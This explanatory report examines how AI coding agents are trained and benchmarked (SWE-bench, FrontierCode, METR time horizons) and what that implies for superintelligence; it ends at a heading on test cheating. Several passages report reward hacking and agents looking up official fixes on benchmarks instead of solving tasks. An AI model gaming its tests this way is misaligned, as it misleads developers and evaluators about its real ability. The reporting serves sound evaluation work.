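# How reliably AI writes code, and what that says about progress toward superintelligence

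## What coding agents are and what superintelligence means

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read and change a software project's files, run the program and respond to the result. Programmers use coding agents to fix bugs, add features and sometimes build whole applications. People also cite these agents as evidence in an older debate about whether and when machines will surpass people at thinking in general. Some observers see success at coding as a sign that general machine intelligence is close. Others expect coding agents to bring it closer, because AI systems are themselves software. Judging either argument requires understanding how a model comes to write code.

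### How a language model learns to write code

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters until the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well across an enormous body of writing, much of it code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) showed how much the code matters. The OpenAI team further trained GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share projects. It then tested models on 164 short programming problems, hand-written for the purpose. GPT-3, without the extra training, solved none of them, while the new model, Codex, solved 28.8% with one attempt at each.

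In the same paper, Chen and colleagues scored each program by running it against unit tests, which are small checks that call a piece of code with a known input and compare the output with the right answer. They argued for this method over comparing a model's program with a reference program, as researchers had often done, because two programs can look quite different and behave identically. A computer can run unit tests without a person, so coding is largely a checkable task. Checkable tasks suit a further stage of training called reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to good scores.

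*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage in detail for a model from the electronics company Xiaomi. Each training task has a written description, a copy of a real project with one working part removed, and a set of hidden tests. The model must write the missing part. The tests are added to the project only at grading, so the model cannot read them while it works. The reward is pass or fail.

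The model makes 32 separate attempts at each task, and the training procedure compares them. In the simplest version of the method, an attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward. If a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0, and 8 of the 32 attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Each passing attempt then has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. The procedure adjusts the parameters to make the steps in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing attempts less probable. If all 32 pass or all 32 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. On 200 tasks kept out of training, the pass rate rose from 35.0% to 44.7%. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) applies the same principle with 64 attempts per problem and up to 200 rounds of interaction in each attempt.

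The quality of the tests matters a great deal, because they can be weak enough to pass wrong programs or strict enough to fail correct ones over an unexpected choice of wording. A model may also raise its score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Ye and colleagues ran each set of tests in six fresh copies of the project. The tests had to fail in two copies with the part missing and pass in four with the original code restored. They also had an agent search every project for leftovers, such as a compiled copy of the deleted code, from which a model could recover the solution without writing it. The filtering seems to have helped, since training on 3,000 filtered tasks produced better results on three sets of test problems than training on about 8,000 unfiltered ones.

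Developers want more from code than passing tests, and some companies train their models to meet those other wants too. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company, which makes a code editor, took a general model and gave it more pretraining on mostly code. Cursor then used reinforcement learning in simulations of real coding sessions, with extra rewards for coding style and communication. The team added some of these rewards during training after it noticed odd habits, such as when the model started leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments.

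### A bug fix, step by step

A model on its own only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in OpenAI's current coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt that contains instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. If the model answers with a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool, and the user gets that answer.

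Suppose an online shop offers free postage on orders of €50 or more, but a customer reports being charged postage on an order of exactly €50. A coding agent might handle the report much as Claude Code does in an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. It reads the report, searches the project for "postage", and opens the most likely file, where it finds a line that waives the charge when the total is greater than 50. It changes the condition to "50 or more" and runs the project's tests. One test fails because the refund code has its own copy of the old rule, and the two copies no longer match. The error message is added to the prompt, the model requests a second edit, and the tests pass. The agent then adds a test for an order of exactly €50 and submits the work as a pull request, a proposed change that a project maintainer accepts or sends back.

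The loop ends when the model stops calling tools, and nothing in it guarantees that the fix is right. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes the outcome of a similar small job as something the agent "believes works". The prompt also grows with every tool call, but the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Harnesses therefore replace older material with a summary, and Anthropic warns that this may lose detailed instructions from early in a session.

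Many real requests are also less clear than the postage example. In one task from Cursor's own collection, a developer complains that an operation reports failure after three attempts, although the second and third succeeded. The error comes from a tool that translates the code into an older form of the language, not from the developer's code, and the logs contain unrelated warnings that could mislead someone investigating the problem.

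Agents that can attempt such work are recent. In 2021 a version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, which completed code as a programmer typed. Chat assistants that answered requests came next, and then agents. A May 2025 update to OpenAI's *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (2021) uses the name Codex for a cloud-based agent that works on many tasks in parallel. *November Inflection* (2026), a note on the website of the software author Martin Fowler, puts the turning point at November 2025, when Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5. It quotes Adam Tornhill, who has programmed for almost four decades, stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 and has directed agents since. These accounts come from enthusiasts, though leading AI companies now report that models write most of their new code.

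### General intelligence and superintelligence

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creative work in science. The definition leaves open what the system runs on and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can, because Bostrom did not regard them as intellects and because they do worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book, as quoted by the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

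General intelligence is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means competence across most kinds of cognitive work, including work the system wasn't specially trained to do. In a chapter on the ethics of AI, Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote that the AI programs of their time lacked this generality. Those programs could match or beat people, but each only in the one domain it was built for.

Their example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not play checkers. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also explains that Deep Blue was not superintelligent, because it was smart only within chess, and even there its lead over the best humans was small. Chess programs have since become far stronger than any human player, but a program can be superhuman at chess and still have no competence in medicine or law. Yorick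 Wilks pointed out in a 2019 lecture at Gresham College that this is why the definition has to mention many domains. Computers have outperformed people in narrow domains for decades, beginning with arithmetic.

A coding agent is harder to classify than Deep Blue because its underlying model usually learned from text on a wide range of subjects before it specialised, and programming draws on more kinds of knowledge than chess does. Still, writing better software than any human would not by itself meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

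### Coding as a sign and coding as a cause

So any route from coding to superintelligence needs a further step, and people have proposed two. The first is to treat coding skill as evidence of general ability. Programming seems to require a broad set of abilities, such as understanding a vague request, planning, finding the cause of a failure and changing course, so a system that programs well probably has those abilities in general. *AGI is Here*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Its author, who wrote code with the newest models every day, could delegate more to them than he would expect of a junior engineer, and concluded that they could reason, plan, pursue goals and attempt most human tasks. One reader replied that he was judging the models in the area for which their makers had most designed them, and that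 they were much less competent elsewhere. Another had seen earlier models plan well while coding but become confused by tasks only slightly removed from it. The author later conceded that he had not tried to make a rigorous argument. The objection is still serious, because it is uncertain whether training on checkable tasks produces skill at other kinds of work.

On the other route, coding ability would help bring about superintelligence. AI researchers write programs to prepare data, train models and test them, so better coding agents could shorten the work of building better AI. Some of this already happens on a small scale. In *CodeMidas*, agents did much of the work of making the training tasks: they chose which part of a project to remove, wrote the descriptions and tests, and looked for flaws. Ye and colleagues designed the pipeline, and the result was a better coding agent. Cursor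 reports that developers increasingly have agents monitor experiments and analyse data. If each generation of AI did more of the work of building the next, the result would be recursive self-improvement, which in some accounts ends in superintelligence.

Either of these inferences could hold without the other. An agent that was excellent at programming and poor at everything else would be no sign of general intelligence, but it could still speed up AI research by writing training software and repairing failed experiments. Cursor's model, which the company specialised entirely in coding, is a modest step toward such an agent.

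The reverse case is a system with general abilities but too little computing power to use them. Bostrom stressed that superintelligence needs hardware as well as software. He estimated that the human brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12. By those figures, the hardware was roughly 70 to 70,000 times too slow, and even a perfect program would not have closed the gap. The estimates are rough, but a similar shortage could arise today if a general system cost so much to run that its owner could afford only a few copies, or if it proposed more experiments than the available chips could run.

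Evidence against one argument may therefore not weaken the other. Proof that coding agents do badly outside programming would weaken the argument that coding is a sign of progress toward superintelligence, but would have almost no effect on the argument that coding is a cause of it. The argument that coding is a cause would be weaker if chips, and not programmers' time, set the pace of AI research.

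### Four claims about coding

Both arguments start from the observation that AI is good at coding, which combines four separate claims: AI writes correct code, it finishes long jobs, it does so reliably, and the software it produces is useful.

Correctness is a property of a single piece of code, so a model can write a correct program and still be very unreliable. For three sample problems, Chen and colleagues report that a single attempt by Codex has a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance, respectively, of passing the tests. Even at 0.005, a hundred independent attempts have about a 39% chance of including a correct one (1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39). This is how the model's overall score could rise from 28.8% with one attempt per problem to 70.2% with a hundred. The higher figure is the share of problems the model solved at least once. Somebody who asks once and has no tests to pick out the good answer should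 expect a success rate nearer the lower figure.

Finishing a long job is different again, because its many steps depend on one another. An agent may write each function correctly and still lose track of the job's purpose. It may also submit work that is wrong. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites an evaluation of four models on 50 tasks in which one model submitted work in every trial and solved the task in 44% of them. She adds that even a passing result does not show whether another run would succeed or whether the tests covered the behaviour that mattered.

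Cursor finds that a model's scores on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, often only loosely match its usefulness to developers. Developers also care about readable code, speed and cost, and they seldom spell out what they want. In Cursor's own benchmark, a typical request is 390 characters long and leads to 181 changed lines. In the public benchmarks it compares, typical descriptions are 1,185 to 3,055 characters long and typical changes are 7 to 10 lines. Cursor sells a coding model and has an interest in promoting its own benchmark, but these figures are simple counts, and they describe quite different kinds of work.

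## Correct code, as judged by tests and by reviewers

Most published scores for coding models measure functional correctness, which means that a program passes a given set of tests. Suppose an online shop lets customers pay in instalments and asks a model for a function that splits a total, in cents, into equal parts. The model writes:

```python
def instalments(total, n):
    return [total // n] * n
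```

The `//` sign divides and drops any remainder. The shop has one test that checks that 900 cents in three parts gives 300 each, and another that checks that 1,000 cents in four parts gives 250 each. The function passes both. But a customer who splits 1,000 cents into three parts pays 333 cents three times, for a total of 999, so the shop loses a cent.

A third test would catch that mistake. Other faults are harder to test for. The model might add the spare cent to the last instalment when the shop's terms require the first payment to be the largest. The total would be right and every test would pass, but the function would not do what the shop intended, because nobody had told the model about the terms. Even a version that followed the terms might not be fit to merge, meaning good enough for the project's maintainers to accept, because they may already have a function for dividing money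 and not want to maintain a second.

### How a bug report becomes a scored task

Chen and colleagues wrote 164 short problems to test Codex, and the set, called HumanEval, became a standard benchmark. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) cites it as the typical example of the older approach, which scored AI-written code by unit tests alone and so missed whether people could read and maintain it. HumanEval also left out much of a programmer's job, since each problem asked for one self-contained function and never required the model to work in a large project.

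Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, instead built their tasks from 2,294 real problems in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each problem pairs an issue, which is a bug report or request, with the pull request that resolved it. According to Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, the benchmark uses only pull requests that maintainers merged and that changed the project's tests. The agent receives the issue text and a copy of the project from just before the fix. It does not see the developer's fix, known as the gold patch, or the tests that will grade its work.

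One task comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user had reported that a function for solving equations of the form x^n = a modulo p left out the solution x = 0 when p divides a. The agent edits the code, and a grading program then runs two groups of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed before the change and should still pass. The agent gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

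In October 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. Some of the early progress came from better harnesses. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), GPT-4 solved about 1.7% when a simple search chose which files it saw, and about 12.5% with SWE-agent, a harness that gave it better tools for viewing and editing files.

OpenAI published a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the problems, with three checking each one, and kept 500 that had clear descriptions and fair tests. Brand and Denain report that reviewers expected an engineer who knew the code to finish 91% of the 500 in less than an hour, and that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. The best agents passed 70% by late 2025. In April 2026, a commenter in the Hacker News thread *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier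 coding capabilities*, who identified himself as a co-creator of SWE-bench, put the top score at 93.9% and called the benchmark saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

By then OpenAI had stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%).

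OpenAI picked problems that its model kept failing, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Even if the other 418 problems were all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be faulty, well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025 after checking 40 unsolved problems by hand.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a detail the description never mentioned. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. A correct solution that uses any other name fails before the tests check what the code does. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. The SymPy task is one of these. The developer's pull request fixed three issues and the tests check all three, but the description given to the agent covers only one, so models often fixed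 that issue correctly and still failed.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the problems or their answers during training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on every task in the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number.

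OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination adds to a score, but the amount could be large. If the 82 faulty problems were unfair, a model with no inside knowledge would score at most about 84%. A model that scores 93.9% fails only about 30 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones. It may have remembered the fixes, although a strong model can also guess the names a project's developers would choose.

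In the same post, OpenAI advised other companies to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark designed to resist contamination. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's public tasks come from projects with licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes altered versions of the code to share them on the same terms. Scale Labs expected AI companies to avoid training on such code. It also took tasks from start-ups' private code. At launch, the best models solved about 23% of the public tasks.

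The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) marked as broken. In the other, five engineers looked at each task and marked 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

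Broken tasks can push a score in either direction. Imagine a benchmark of 100 tasks, 30 of them broken, and a model that can really do 70% of both the sound and the broken tasks. If the tests for the broken tasks are so strict that they reject every solution, the model scores 49, which is 70% of the 70 sound tasks. If those tests are so weak that any attempt passes, it scores 49 plus 30, or 79. SWE-bench Pro has both kinds of fault. The engineers judged that tests checked too little in 9.4% of all tasks, while the figure from the AI-assisted review was 4.1%. The top model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the model passed at least 56 broken ones.

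Some agents look up the answers to benchmark tasks. In tests for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, caught agents searching a project's saved history, or GitHub itself, for the official fix. It removed the history and blocked GitHub. Scale Labs reports in *SWE Atlas* that it had to change a related benchmark in July 2026 after newer models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, began looking up fixes in similar ways. CAIS also found that the harness could matter as much as the model. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 solved 37.4% of SWE-bench Pro with a plain harness and 52.1% with OpenAI's own.

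Tests on private code help show how much of the improvement is real, because models are unlikely to have seen the answers. The data company Snowflake built 65 tasks from pull requests its engineers had merged, and its *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* reports that the best agent solved 62 of them at least once in three attempts. The top agent was Snowflake's own, but it is hard to see how memorization could explain that result. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports a much lower top score, 38.8% by Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on private business software where a change to billing or tax may affect several services. The two results are not directly comparable, because Real-SWE has only ten tasks and its score is not the share solved at least once. Both suggest that current models can fix unfamiliar code, and together they suggest that success depends heavily on the kind of job.

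### What maintainers accept

Better tests would still not show whether a patch is fit to merge. In March 2026, Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which maintainers judged this for 296 AI-written pull requests. The four reviewers were active maintainers of three projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. The pull requests covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, four from Anthropic plus OpenAI's GPT-5.

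METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch. The maintainers either accepted it or asked for changes and gave their main reason. They could not run the project's usual automatic checks, but METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review easier on the agents.

In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. It checked this assumption on a small group of failed patches covering 27 issues, and found one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests. OpenAI's audit suggests that tests reject valid fixes more often on the hardest problems. If so, METR's acceptance rates are a little too low.

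Reviewers also disagree with one another, and a maintainer may reject a good patch. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. Scores on the benchmark's own tests need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass them.

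On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates and 34.9 points higher than their unadjusted ones. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 57.6% of issues and that maintainers accepted its patches on 22.7%, or 33.4% after the adjustment, which divides by 0.68. By those averages, maintainers would reject about four in ten of the patches that pass the tests, though METR summarizes the share as "roughly half".

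The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so its true value could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. A baseline of 55% would shrink the gap to about 16 points, and one of 81% would widen it to about 30. The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its result may reflect that person's standards more than the project.

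METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some patches had poor code quality, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not fix the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models in this respect. Strict taste does not explain the whole gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions. Even when METR counted every patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores were only about half their test scores.

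The agents had one attempt and could not respond to the review, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. Many complaints about style would take an agent minutes to fix. METR acknowledges this limitation and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. It thinks better instructions would probably solve many of the problems.

The models are also old by now, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports Becker's view that AI improves fast enough to close even a tenfold gap quickly. METR's data don't show clearly whether this gap is closing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was only weakly significant, and it mostly disappeared when METR included only models that were the best available at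 release.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that agents made on GitHub in everyday use. Maintainers merged 71.48% of them. The unmerged ones tended to be larger and to fail more automatic checks. The merge rate is much higher than in METR's study, probably in part because developers choose which jobs to give an agent, ask it for corrections and throw away bad attempts before anyone else sees them.

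A merge does not prove that the code works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 merged patches that agents claimed would make software faster. When the researchers measured speed, 18 patches delivered the improvement, while 9 made no significant difference or made the software slower. Of the 30 patches, 28 came with tests, but in 17 cases those tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown that the patch had fixed the problem.

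A rejection also doesn't prove that the code is bad. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists the reasons maintainers gave for closing pull requests as "slop", or careless AI output. Many concern the change itself, such as that it fixed nothing or that nobody needed it. But some maintainers refuse AI-written code on principle, and some gave no reason except that a patch looked AI-generated. Hiding the author, as METR did, removes most of that effect. Maintainers also receive a growing number of bad submissions. In a Linux Foundation survey described in Carter's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026), they estimated that a quarter of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI work.

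### Which benchmarks still separate the best models

The closest thing to a repeat of METR's study with 2026 models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks, spent more than 40 hours on each, and listed the requirements a solution must meet before they would merge it. A solution scores zero if it misses any requirement, and otherwise earns points for further qualities, such as readable code. A language model helps grade these qualities. If the agent writes tests, they may have to fail on the original code to show that they can detect the problem.

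One task asks the agent to make a C++ program send every warning through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a multi-line warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the same message, but if a developer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line would go there, so the solution scored zero. In June 2026 Opus 4.8 had the best results, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

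Cognition has since made the benchmark harder. In version 2.0, from October 2026, the model solutions change 89% more lines on average than in version 1.1, and there are more requirements that a solution must meet. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives these scores:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
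| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

These five models scored within about 10 points of one another on the older version, and their scores span 28 points on the new one. An acceptable solution can still lose points for quality, so a score of 45.5% does not mean that maintainers would reject the other 54.5% of the work. The standard may also be higher than the projects' usual one. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code that the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found flaws in the merged version.

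Writing good tests is still difficult for agents too. In the part of SWE Atlas where agents must write missing tests, the best models score under 45%.

By contrast, 31 entries are tied at 100% on SvelteBench, one developer's benchmark for a web framework. Claude Opus 5.5, the leader on FrontierCode 2.0, scores 93.3%, behind several small, cheap models. With so many models at the top, a gap of a few points is almost no evidence of which one programs better.

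Terminal-Bench, whose tasks agents carry out by typing commands, deals with saturation by replacing its tasks. Version 3.0 had 74 tasks, and at its release the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.4% of them. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, two of them because all the latest models solved them every time, repaired 19 others, and gave agents eight hours for each task. On 24 November 2026, AnotherWrapper's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a page that collects published results, listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 first, with 70.6%. The models had improved since version 3.0, but the tasks and time limits had also changed, so the difference between the two scores is not a clean measure of progress.

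## The length of job that AI can finish

Once models score near the maximum on a benchmark, it is little use for measuring further progress. METR has tried to get around this by measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. Between March 2023 and February 2026, the 50% time horizon of the best models rose from about four minutes to about 12 hours. Press accounts of METR's latest update put it at about a work week.

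### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a person a few seconds. In a nine-minute task, the agent must find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it must speed up a program for testing trades by a factor of 30 while keeping all of the program's functions. A computer scores every task.

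METR then hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, and timed more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4), so a single slow attempt has less influence than it would in an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

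Next, each AI agent attempted each task about eight times. METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks that produce a score, such as how fast a program runs, the agent succeeded if it reached a threshold that represented human performance.

In the last step, METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure chooses the h and β for each model that bring the curve closest to the model's actual results. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

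For example, METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points determine the whole curve. With natural logarithms, β is about 0.58, and the curve predicts that the model will succeed 71% of the time on a one-hour task and 39% of the time on a ten-hour task. The 80% horizon is so much shorter than the 50% horizon because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Among the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter.

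Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed attempts to see why newer models could finish longer tasks. In 12 of 31 failures, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work. OpenAI's later model o1 did this in 2 of 32 failures, although its failures were on harder tasks. In half of its failures, o1 gave up too early.

### What the number means

A time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for 12 hours. METR's page for new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

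A long task also has to be a single connected job. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals another fault.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks close in length to its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it first put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives such a model a two-hour job may therefore gain little by asking it to try again.

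METR's estimate of a task's length depends heavily on whose time it uses. The people it hires know their field but have never seen the project. In a small test on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A fix that takes a maintainer 20 minutes could therefore count as a task of 1 hour 40 minutes to 6 hours. If a company measures tasks by how long its own engineers take, the ones an agent can take over will probably be much shorter than the published horizon.

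### From four minutes to a work week

In January 2026, METR enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, to 31 (METR, 2026). All the estimates below use the larger set. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the others come from METR's January announcement.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
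|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its current figures for these models may differ somewhat.

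The horizons double at roughly regular intervals, so they lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days, or about seven months, for models released from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. On the larger set of tasks, METR found shorter doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

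Some of that acceleration comes from the change in tasks. For models since 2023, the old set gave a doubling time of 165 days. The new set lowered the estimate for GPT-4 by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made progress between them look faster although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall but probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

By early 2026 METR also had too few tasks that the best models failed. To estimate a model's horizon, it needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with little evidence of where the model's ability ended. As a result, the interval for Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she did not take the 12-hour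 figure literally. The human times for the long tasks were also less reliable, since METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks and relied on estimates for the others. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR responded with a harder set of tasks and published the first results on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The report's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set. Models do worse on others, which are open-ended and call for judgement.

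Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information for the finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. "About a work week" is a round figure. If its margin of error were proportionally as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, a 40-hour estimate would have an interval of about 18 to 220 hours.

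A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between METR's January figures of 89 and 131. The tasks changed again after January, so the new figure doesn't show that progress slowed. Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold for the original seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January results, had already described the recent pace as tenfold a year. Its author expected a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of AI companies' spending on computing. There is no sign of a slowdown in the November figure, though a trend fitted to several years of models would be slow to reflect one.

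The larger uncertainty is in the human times. Faisal reports that most of those in the new set are estimates, understandably, because paying several people to spend weeks on each task would be very expensive. But an error in the estimates would affect recent models most. If METR's guesses for the longest tasks are twice the true times, GPT-6 Astra's horizon would be nearer 20 hours than 40, and the trend would lose one doubling at its recent end. GPT-4's horizon would not change, because it depends on short tasks that people have actually done.

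### When a model cheats on the test

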